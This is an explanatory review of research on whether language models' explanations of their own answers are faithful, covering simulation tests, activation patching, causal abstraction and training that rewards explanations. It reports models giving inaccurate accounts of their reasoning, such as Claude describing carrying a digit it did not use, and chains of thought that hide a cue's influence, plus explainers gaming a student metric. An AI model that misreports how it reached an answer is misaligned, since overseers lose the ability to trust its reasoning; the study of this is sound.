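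In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The counterfactual employee was better educated and had been at the company longer. All five students predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

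Such cases were not typical. The first five rows of the table show Mayne and colleagues' averages for the three strongest models in each family. The last three rows use Hong and Roth's experiment on Wikipedia passages, in which the student read chains of thought from the teacher or from one of two other models. The last column is the advantage of the teacher's own explanation divided by the gain from that explanation.

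| Teacher | Gain measured in | Own explanation | Other models' explanations | Advantage | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | NSG (%) | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 | 9% |
| Gemma 3 | NSG (%) | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | NSG (%) | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 12% |
| Claude 4.5 | NSG (%) | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | NSG (%) | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy (points) | 24.0 | 20.9 | 3.1 | 13% |
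| Mistral-7B | Accuracy (points) | 18.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy (points) | 22.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 | 6% |

The two experiments used different tasks, teachers and kinds of explanation, yet both suggest that roughly nine-tenths of the gain remains when another model's explanation replaces the teacher's own. For Mayne and colleagues' teachers, using the teacher's own explanation instead of another model's raises accuracy by about 0.5 to just over 1 percentage point, or about one more correct prediction in every 80 to 200 cases.

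Hong and Roth instead compare how much Llama's reasoning helped students predict different models. It added 24.0 points when they predicted Llama and an average of 18.2 points when they predicted the other two. That comparison changes the teacher, and Mistral's answers were harder to predict from any model's reasoning. The table keeps the teacher fixed and changes the reasoning, which reduces the gap from 5.8 points to 3.1. Hong and Roth do not report matching the models' answers, so some of the swapped reasoning may have argued for a different answer from the teacher's. That would make the advantage of the teacher's own reasoning look larger than it is.

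Mayne and colleagues' figures may also be distorted. According to their formula, they left out students from the teacher's family when testing the teacher's own explanations, but left out students from the other model's family when testing swapped ones. The two averages would then cover different mixes of strong and weak students, which could account for some of a difference this small. Elsewhere they describe leaving out both families, which would avoid the problem.

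The size of the advantage also depends on which models' explanations are swapped. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations only between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.9 NSG points, or 10% to 28% of the gain. It was largest on the breast cancer questions, at 4.6 points, and smallest on the moral dilemmas, at 0.9.

### Explaining the advantage

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. One source of such information is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. For example, a model that has written several hundred words about a patient can use them when it explains its diagnosis.

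Access to written reasoning cannot fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models produce none and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage was 3.4 points with reasoning turned off and 6.4 at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.2's was 8.9 points with reasoning off and 5.7 at the highest setting. Written reasoning may have helped Claude, but there is no sign that it helped GPT-5.2, whose advantage without reasoning is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 13.2).

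Another possibility is introspection, in which the model detects what influenced a particular answer and reports it. In a post about their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues offer a simpler alternative. Models may have learned general facts about themselves during training, for example because planning a long task requires some knowledge of one's abilities and habits. A model could then know that it tends to give weight to an employee's time at a company without detecting that it did so in this case.

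The advantage could arise even without self-knowledge. Suppose a model has learned to treat a short time in the job as the main sign that someone will leave. It will tend to base its decisions on that sign and to mention it when asked to justify them. The decision and the explanation agree because the same network produced both, and a model with different assumptions would mention something else. The swap control can't distinguish this from introspection, because a teacher's own explanations would help more in either case.

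Psychologists have had a similar debate about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson compared people's reports of what had influenced them with the guesses of observers who knew only the situation, and found that the two were often alike. They concluded that people usually explain their behaviour using common theories about what is likely to influence people, rather than by observing their own mental processes. In one study, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the rightmost pair, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

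The other models in a swap test correspond to Nisbett and Wilson's observers. Most of the gain survives the swap, as their account would predict, since models trained on similar text will have similar theories about heart disease. A small advantage for a model's own explanations is also compatible with their account. They accepted that people know private facts about themselves, such as their history and what they were paying attention to. A person can use such facts to guess better than an observer without observing any mental process.

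The observers in the swap test explained their own answers and never saw how the teacher had answered other questions. Mayne and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that self-explanations contain information that no one could derive from the teacher's inputs and outputs. A model that had studied thousands of the teacher's decisions might write equally useful explanations.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, which is stronger evidence of privileged access than a swap of explanations. The researchers found this on simple tasks, such as predicting a property of a short answer, but could not obtain the same result on more complex ones. They also tested direct predictions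 rather than explanations, and a model that predicts its own behaviour well could still explain it poorly.

### Source and accuracy

Whatever its cause, the size of the advantage doesn't measure how much of the explanation is true, because another model's explanation may also be true of the teacher. If two models both diagnose heart disease mainly from chest pain, an accurate explanation of one also describes the other, and swapping their explanations should make no difference. If all the models reasoned alike, every teacher could explain itself perfectly and the advantage would still be zero.

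A simple calculation shows how little the advantage settles. Suppose that true explanations all help equally and false ones do not help at all. If the teacher's own explanations are always true, and another model's are true of the teacher a share t of the time, then

advantage ÷ gain from own explanations = 1 − t

An advantage of 5% to 12% of the gain would then mean that other models' explanations are true of the teacher 88% to 95% of the time. But the figures could be the same if most explanations were false and 90% of the gain came from persuading students to keep the original answer.

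The swap would be more informative if researchers separately analyzed cases where the two models agree about the original input but disagree about the counterfactual. In those cases, an explanation that leads students to the other model's answer will mislead them about the teacher, as Claude's did about GPT-5.2. When the models agree about both inputs, the same explanation can lead to the right prediction for either model, which dilutes the average advantage. Mayne and colleagues report the advantage over all cases together. A large advantage where the models disagree would be good evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the teacher, but they could still reliably indicate what the teacher will do while giving a wrong account of how it decides.

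## Testing explanations against the teacher's internal computation

To find out how a teacher produces its answers, researchers have to examine the computation between its input and output. Recording its internal states is not enough, because a network can hold information that it never uses. Researchers can run a stronger test by changing one of those states while the teacher is running and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Students in a simulation test receive only inputs, explanations and the teacher's ordinary answers, so they cannot run this test.

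### Changing a state inside the teacher

The two imaginary lenders show what such a test adds. They make the same decisions, but one counts conditions and the other looks them up in a table. Suppose the counting lender checks income first, then debt, then payments, and keeps a running total of the conditions met. Ann meets only the payment condition, so her total is 0 after two checks and 1 at the end. Ben meets only the income condition, so his total is 1 after two checks and still 1 at the end. The lender rejects both.

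An engineer processes Ann's application again, but replaces her total after two checks with Ben's. The lender adds 1 for her payments, reaches 2 and approves the loan, as the counting explanation implies. The table lender has no running total to replace, because it turns each application into a row number and reads the decision from that row. If the engineer gives it Ben's row number instead of Ann's, it returns Ben's decision, a rejection.

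Researchers do the same to neural networks by activation patching. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with a model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each word, while it reads the sentence about Rome. Then they run the sentence about Paris and replace the activations at one place with the recorded ones. If the answer changes to "Italy", the model was using information from that place to choose the country. In symbols, the effect of the swap is

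effect = d( M(x), M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)) )

Here M(x) is the model's output for the Paris sentence x, h(x) and h(x′) are the activations at the chosen place for the Paris and Rome sentences, and d measures how much two outputs differ.

Patching alone shows where a network keeps the information it uses. To test an explanation, researchers also need to know in advance what a swap should do if the explanation is true. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) worked out how to do this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They write the explanation as a small algorithm with named intermediate values, such as the running total, and map each value to a place in the network. An interchange intervention takes a value from the run on one input and inserts it into the run on another. The researchers do this in both the algorithm and the network, and compare the results:

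interchange accuracy = E[ 1{network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap} ]

If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified description whose steps have the same effects as the parts of the network they stand for. The formula resembles the one for simulation accuracy, but it compares outputs after a change inside the network, so two teachers that give the same answers without such a change can get different scores.

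Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a similar swap on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. A student would predict "Austin" from either explanation.

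Lindsey and colleagues looked for features, patterns of activity that respond to a recognizable concept. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but had little effect on those for naming a capital. The researchers conclude that the model did reason in two steps, although it also used a shortcut.

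### How Claude added 36 and 59

The same researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum as near 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. Another group computed the last digit, 5, by combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9. Claude answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in text but learned to add by a separate process that produced a different method.

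Claude's account could still help a student a lot. Suppose a student adds each column correctly but doesn't know about carrying, so predicts 85 for 36 + 59. Of the 100 pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and need a carry. If Claude always adds correctly, this student predicts 55% of its answers. After reading that Claude carried the 1, the student starts carrying and predicts all of them. The simulation gain is 45 percentage points and the NSG is 100%.

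A student who can already add predicts every answer without an explanation, so the gain is zero and the NSG is undefined because there is no room for improvement. The results would be the same if Claude really had carried the 1. Replacing Claude's explanation with another model's probably wouldn't reveal that Claude didn't carry the 1 either, since most models would describe the same school method.

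A model's mistakes might reveal that its explanation is false. A model that sometimes forgot to carry would give answers that were 10 too low, and only for sums that need a carry. A model that misjudged the size of the sum could be 10 too high or too low, whether or not the sum needed a carry. But students would need many wrong answers to detect the difference, and a model that is good at adding makes few mistakes.

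Researchers could distinguish the two accounts with a single sum by replacing Claude's internal features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with those for "ends in 1 plus ends in 2" and leaving the estimate unchanged. If Claude carries, it would now have nothing to carry and would answer 83. If it combines a last digit with a separate estimate near 92, it would answer 93.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Claude had to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number plus the year before the journal was founded, and Claude used some of the same addition features to predict 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This shows that the features affect the last digit, but it does not rule out that Claude carries the 1, because both sums require it.

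The evidence that Claude did not carry comes mainly from incomplete tracing of its features. The researchers trace a second model that has more interpretable parts but only approximates Claude, then test their conclusions on Claude itself. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

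### Tests with a known or measured answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model to make choices for reasons they set themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent compared options on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so that no one could guess the agent's preferences. They then trained the models on 50 choices per agent that followed these weights. The weights never appeared in the training data.

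The models learned the preferences well. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights behind 5,000 new choices, and these estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. They then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, and the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions of the models that had not learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the accuracy of the reports.

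Further training on correct reports about half the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not planted. For 100 new agents, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues did not give the reports to a student, but a rough calculation suggests what one would gain. Suppose the student adds up the attributes using the reported weights, the teacher does the same using its actual weights, and the differences between options are random and equally variable on every attribute. If r is the correlation between the two sets of weights, the student's accuracy is approximately

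accuracy = 1 − θ/180°, where cos θ = r

A student without a report would be right half the time. A correlation of 0.54 gives an accuracy of about 68%, and a correlation of 0.74 gives about 77%. In this setting, a more accurate explanation produces a larger gain because it describes how each attribute affects the choice, which is also what the student has to predict.

The study does not test claims about the steps a model takes to reach a choice. A model that scores each condo and compares the totals would make the same choices, and get the same estimated weights, as one that adds up the weighted differences between the condos. Plunkett and colleagues also say they don't know whether the models introspected to produce their reports. Learning the preferences might have taught the models to describe themselves accurately without introspection.

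Li and colleagues tested statements about a model's internal computation by comparing them with the measured effects of interventions. They made many swaps like the one between Paris and Rome in Qwen3-8B, chosen so that half changed its answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether a swap would change the answer, and to what. The trained copy got both parts right for 64.0% of new swaps. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another developer, got both right for 54.1% after the same training, and Qwen3-8B without this training did so for 5.0%.

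The training therefore taught the model something true about the effects of its internal states. But the explanations were short predictions about single swaps, and more than a third were at least partly wrong. A model could predict such effects without being able to describe the algorithm that produces them.

Qwen's advantage over Llama might also come from having activations in a familiar format. The models that predicted the effect of a swap received the inserted activations as part of the question, and a copy of Qwen should read Qwen's activations more easily. Another experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers trained models to describe what features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations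 into its own format.

### Grading the simulation test itself

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested measures of faithfulness, including simulatability, on pairs of models they had made to give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they edited one copy of a model to store Rihanna's occupation as researcher and another to store it as lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that mentions research is true of only the first copy. For the first copy, a good measure should score that explanation higher than the one about law.

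The grade is the share of pairs for which the true explanation gets the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava compare it with a chance level of 50%. The table gives the grades of four measures on four tasks, with the grade for Qwen2.5-7B first in each cell and the grade for Gemma-2-9B second. CC-SHAP checks whether the input words that most influenced the answer also most influenced the explanation. The paraphrasing test rewords a chain of thought and checks that the model's confidence in its answer stays the same. The filler test replaces the chain of thought with dots and checks that this confidence changes.

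| Measure | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Reasoning from several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 1.3% / 7.7% | 0.8% / 0.7% | 1.1% / 1.1% | 0.5% / 2.0% |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 55.4% / 54.0% | 34.5% / 89.8% | 55.1% / 46.6% | 47.5% / 56.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 56.1% / 56.3% | 56.1% / 50.9% | 60.9% / 58.1% | 51.0% / 53.5% |
| Filler | 82.4% / 28.0% | 55.4% / 55.1% | 43.2% / 26.6% | 51.5% / 47.0% |

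Simulatability looks far worse than chance, probably because the grade counts ties as failures. The simulatability score is the simulation gain on a single question, and the prediction without an explanation is the same for both members of a pair. The true explanation therefore scores higher only if the student is right after reading it and wrong after reading the false one. If the student is right both times, the explanations tie. Zaman and Srivastava found that other measures also got very low grades when they could give only two scores. The filler test's grade, for instance, fell from 82.4% to 0.8%.

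A fairer grade would count each tie as half a success. If W is the share of pairs in which the true explanation wins and L the share in which the false one wins, that grade is

adjusted grade = W + (1 − W − L)/2 = 50% + (W − L)/2

The published figures include W but not L. Even if the false explanation never won, the adjusted grade would be 53.9% for Gemma on fact checking and at most 51% in the other seven cases. Simulatability was therefore close to chance at best, rather than almost always wrong, as the published grades might suggest.

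This result is expected, because both explanations leak the same answer. A student can conclude that Rihanna is not a singer from reading either that she is a researcher or that she is a lawyer. A counterfactual question, such as whether Rihanna is a researcher, would distinguish the two copies, because only one should answer "yes". The result therefore counts against the simplest version of the test but does not show how well NSG would do.

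The grades also depend on whether the edits worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the models' beliefs by stating new facts in the prompt, without altering the networks. They checked the edits by measuring whether a model predicted the text of the supposedly true explanation better than that of the false one. It did for most pairs in three of the tasks, but for fewer than half of the analogies, so the labels "true" and "false" are unreliable for analogies. When they changed the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B instead, simulatability still scored no more than 2.2% on the three tasks they could test.

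### Giving students information from inside the teacher

Some researchers do the reverse and use students to judge explanations made from a teacher's internal states. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour by language models, mostly from real users' prompts, and ran experiments to find its causes. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

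The student, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. In some tests it could also use one of three tools for reading the teacher's activations. One tool answers questions about an activation, another describes it in ordinary language, and the third breaks it down into labelled features. None of them improved the student's predictions for either of two teachers. The results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the student.

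The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the student about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the researchers had changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected the two. An automated judge found that the tool that writes ordinary descriptions explicitly stated cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. A tool might correctly report that Gemma was representing a range when it read "max" and "min" without telling the student that renaming them would prevent the mistake.

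The lack of a gain is therefore weak evidence about whether the tools describe activations accurately. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the student alter the teacher's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the student had to predict. Their study judges explanations by prediction, so unlike Zaman and Srivastava's, it does not test whether prediction tracks faithfulness.

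Poché and colleagues found that students could predict a model's answers equally well from very different descriptions of its internal states. The model classified short biographies by occupation. One method of analysing its activations represented "dentist" by words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave words such as "professor" and "faculty", which suggest a different occupation. In tests with dentists, physicians and surgeons, students predicted 71.2% of the model's answers with either description. They could see the names of the occupations and probably relied on what they already knew about those occupations.

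When the researchers replaced the occupation names with labels such as "Class_0", the highest-scoring explanation only revealed which occupation each label stood for. It outscored every method that analysed the activations, although it contained no information about how the model classified anyone.

A student can also predict a teacher's internal state instead of its answer. Li and colleagues had a language model read a description of a feature, such as "city names", and predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Two teachers that give the same answers could get different scores, because the score depends on their internal responses. But the test shows only what makes a feature respond, and a feature can respond to city names without affecting the model's answer.

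### Comparison with erasure tests

Attributions have a longer history of competing tests. The most common remove words from the input and measure the effect on the teacher. If p(·) is the teacher's confidence in its original answer, x the full text and e the highlighted words, the two scores that Pruthi and colleagues compared with their own are

sufficiency = p(e) subtracted from p(x), where lower is better

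comprehensiveness = p(x without e) subtracted from p(x), where higher is better

The table compares these scores with the accuracy of one of the students, a large version of BERT trained on 2,000 film reviews with attention regularization. This student's accuracy was 93.0% without explanations. DeepLIFT, one of the methods in the table, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.

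| Highlighted words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.32 | 93.1% |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.28 | 95.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 | 94.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.39 | 0.06 | 94.2% |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.04 | 93.1% |

LIME helped this student no more than random words did. DeepLIFT was worse than random words on sufficiency, yet it helped the student almost as much as integrated gradients did. Across all students and tasks, the average rank correlation between the simulation and erasure rankings was 0.39. If there are no ties, the two kinds of test put a pair of methods in the same order about 70% of the time. Two simulation rankings made with different students or learning methods agreed about 76% of the time. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of student.

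The erasure tests cannot show which ranking is right. A review reduced to a tenth of its words is unlike the teacher's usual inputs, so the teacher's confidence may change because the text is strange. The simulation test can miss a faithful explanation. If LIME highlights the words that matter most to the teacher, but they are obvious ones like "terrible", a student may gain nothing because it would have relied on them anyway.

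Removing words may be even less informative with large language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that these models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed. The models may also refuse to answer when a text looks unnatural, or change their answer when a comma is missing. The researchers see some value in the tests, because an explanation is doubtful if removing a word it cites as important doesn't change the answer. But a changed answer does not show that the missing word was the reason for the original answer.

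Both kinds of test measure only the teacher's outputs, so they could not distinguish the two lenders. Closer agreement between the tests would therefore not establish mechanistic faithfulness.

### When several accounts fit the same network

Tests inside the network have their own weakness, because more than one explanation can pass them. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training very small networks on logical functions, so that they could list and check all the candidate explanations. One such function is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another could check whether only the first is true or only the second is.

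The researchers found that several circuits, or parts of a network, could each reproduce the network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, more than one could pass interchange tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match the network in several places. They suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary to predict and control a network. But if several explanations pass, passing does not show that any one of them is the only correct description of how the network works.

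The problem is worse when researchers can map an algorithm to a network in any way they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any algorithm to any network. They also demonstrated this on language models with random parameters, which could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Mapping an algorithm that solves this task to these models still achieved an interchange accuracy of 100%.

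The table lender shows how a mapping can do this. Suppose the lender writes its row numbers with three digits, one each for income, debt and payments. Each digit is 1 if the applicant meets that condition and 0 if they don't. Ann's row is 001 and Ben's is 100. An analyst claims that the first two digits represent the running total, with 00 standing for 0, 01 and 10 for 1, and 11 for 2. Replacing Ann's first two digits with Ben's gives 101, which is listed in the table as an approval.

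The counting explanation implies this result, and the same swap works for every pair of applicants. The explanation therefore gets a perfect score even though the lender never counts. The counting happens in the analyst's mapping, which treats 01 and 10 as the same total.

Researchers can reduce this risk by limiting the mapping's complexity. Most allow only linear mappings, which treat an intermediate value as a direction or a set of directions in the network's activity. This makes a successful test more convincing, but the test may reject a true explanation if the network stores its intermediate values nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way yet to decide how much complexity to allow. A useful control is to try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence for the explanation.

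The same difficulty arises with 36 + 59. A network that receives both numbers has enough information to determine whether a carry is needed, so a flexible enough mapping could probably find a "carried 1" inside Claude. Lindsey and colleagues labelled features by the texts that activate them before measuring the effects of interventions, which gave them less freedom to fit their account to the results. They describe the labels as rough interpretations. Their conclusion that Claude did not carry the 1 therefore depends on whether these features are the right units for describing its arithmetic.

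## Training explanations to raise the student's accuracy

A researcher who trusts the student's accuracy as a measure of explanations can also reward a model during training for explanations that raise that accuracy. Flaws in the measure matter more in training than in testing, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the explanations more faithful.

### Early attempts

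Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020, alongside their leakage-adjusted score. One language model answered questions and explained its answers, and another, the student, predicted those answers. The researchers trained the two together. In one version, they rewarded each explanation by

reward = α · p(y | x, e) − (1 − α) · p(y | e)

Here x is the question, e is the explanation, p is the probability that the student gives to the first model's actual answer y, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards explanations that help the student predict the answer, and the second penalizes leakage. The reward applied only to the explanations, so it did not directly push the model towards answers that the student expected.

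The benefits were small. With the more stable of two training methods, the leakage-adjusted score improved significantly in only one of four comparisons, from −15.8 to −10.1, so those explanations still did more harm than good. In another comparison, the share of explanations that leaked fell from 86% to 75%. Hase and colleagues warn that models trained together may come to use language in ways that people don't. Even without joint training, people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by about 13 points on average.

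Treviso and Martins's message-passing game had a cruder version of this problem. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) reports that the game's explainer sometimes learned to highlight only punctuation or very common words, which revealed the answer.

Fernandes and colleagues avoid this by withholding explanations during the test, as Pruthi and colleagues do. Their explanations come from the teacher's attention. A modern network has many attention heads, each of which distributes its own weights over the input, and researchers often just average them. Fernandes and colleagues instead learn how much each head should count, choosing the mixture from which a student learns best. This requires one optimization inside another:

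inner: θ*(φ) = the θ that minimizes E_train[ L_sim(S_θ(x), T(x)) + β · L_expl(E_S(x), E_φ(x)) ]

outer: φ* = the φ that minimizes E_held-out[ L_sim(S_θ*(φ)(x), T(x)) ]

The student S has parameters θ, and φ holds the importance of each of the teacher's attention heads. L_sim penalizes differences between the student's output and the teacher's. L_expl penalizes differences between the student's attention, E_S, and the explanation, E_φ, and β sets the weight of this penalty. In the inner problem, the student learns from the teacher's answers and explanations. In the outer problem, the researchers adjust φ, but not the teacher itself, so that the resulting student does better on inputs without explanations. Solving the inner problem completely before every adjustment would take too long, so they alternate single steps on the two problems.

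The table shows how often students matched a teacher that classified film reviews, depending on the explanations and the number of training reviews.

| Explanations | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Attention, all heads equally | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Attention, last layer only | 80.9% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
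| Attention, learned mixture | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

The learned mixture helped most when the student had few reviews. In image classification, its advantage over no explanations was only 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The teacher classified 91% of the reviews correctly, so most of the student's rise from 84.8% to 92.8% could come from learning to classify reviews. Training through the student's attention may also favour explanations made from attention, as in Pruthi and colleagues' tests.

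Fernandes and colleagues claim that their explanations are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the learned mixture scored 0.73 for agreement with the words people had marked in reviews, compared with 0.68 when all heads counted equally. The best single head scored 0.75, but the researchers could identify it only by using people's marks. Three volunteers who ranked explanations of images also preferred the learned mixture. The researchers caution against judging explanations by simulation alone.

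Plausibility and the student's accuracy could have risen together for a reason unrelated to the teacher. People mark the words that express an opinion of the film, and those words also help a student learn to classify reviews. An explainer that highlighted them more would improve on both measures even if the teacher relied on something else. Researchers could check this by switching off the heads with the most weight and seeing whether the teacher's answers change more than when they switch off other heads.

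### Counterfactual Simulation Training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies the idea to the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The training aims to make this reasoning show what the model relies on, even if that is something it should ignore. Because the same model produces the reasoning and the answer, training the reasoning can also change how the teacher behaves.

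The method uses pairs of questions, each with two possible answers. In the main version, the two questions are identical except that one contains a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer B. The teacher answers both. A prompted student reads the question with the cue, the teacher's reasoning and its answer, and predicts what the teacher answered without the cue. Hase and Potts label the reasoning faithful if the prediction is right. As a baseline, the student also predicts without the reasoning.

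When the reasoning fails this test, an untrained copy of the teacher rewrites it, with instructions to state openly that the cue influenced the answer. It tries up to ten times, until the student predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful text more likely and the failed text less likely, by minimizing

loss = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the successful and failed reasoning for question x, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the answers that follow them. The researchers set λ to 0.4. The weight R is larger when reading the reasoning changed whether the student answered correctly. They repeat the whole process for up to six rounds.

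In a second version, a language model writes a more general counterfactual, for example asking about the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. Hase and Potts look for questions that the teacher and the student would answer differently, so that the student can't succeed just by giving its own answer. Rewriting succeeds for nearly all the failures with cues, but for at most 70% to 80% of those with general counterfactuals. For the general counterfactuals, the teacher therefore also writes 16 versions of its reasoning, and training favours the ones that help the student.

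Accuracy is a poor score for the cues, because most cues don't change the answer. On a set of exam questions, the six cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing changed 16% of the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. A student that always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time. They therefore use the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Recall is the share of changed answers that the student labels as changed by the cue. The false positive rate is the share of unchanged answers that it labels as changed. A student that always predicts "no change" has a recall of zero, so its G-mean is also zero.

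A student's G-mean can rise to 50% without the student learning anything about which answers the cue changed. If the student predicts "changed" at random for a share t of the questions, its recall and false positive rate both equal t. Its G-mean is then √(t(1 − t)), which reaches 50% when t is one half.

Something similar happened when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own unexpected behaviour. Before training, its explanations almost never named a user's opinion as the cause of an answer. Afterwards, they named it as the cause of 84% of the answers it had changed and 82% of those it had not. By the formula above, G-mean rose from about 10% to 39%, although the explanations barely distinguished the two cases.

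### What improved

With cues, gpt-oss-120b's G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets, well above what guessing could produce. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false positive rate stayed below 3%. (These rates imply a G-mean rise of about 57 points, above the reported range, so they may come from a different run or average.) The student's baseline predictions hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not from more predictable answers.

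The skill also carried over to some new material. Hase and Potts trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on exam questions with cues, and its G-mean rose by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. In another experiment, explaining the test to Qwen3-235B in its instructions added 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

General counterfactuals gave a much smaller improvement, of about 2 points in accuracy. The table shows where it came from.

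| Dataset | Task | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | The gain from reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points |
| ETHICS-justice | Whether a reason justifies an action | The gain from reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 3.0 points |
| ETHICS-commonsense | Whether an action is wrong | Accuracy rose because the teacher's answers became easier to predict |
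| MMLU-Pro-law | Legal questions | Accuracy rose because the teacher's answers became easier to predict |

On the last two datasets, the student improved about as much without the reasoning as with it, so the simulation gain barely changed. Someone who saw only the student's accuracy with explanations would wrongly credit the reasoning with the improvement. On a fifth dataset, the exam questions in MMLU, general counterfactuals produced no improvement.

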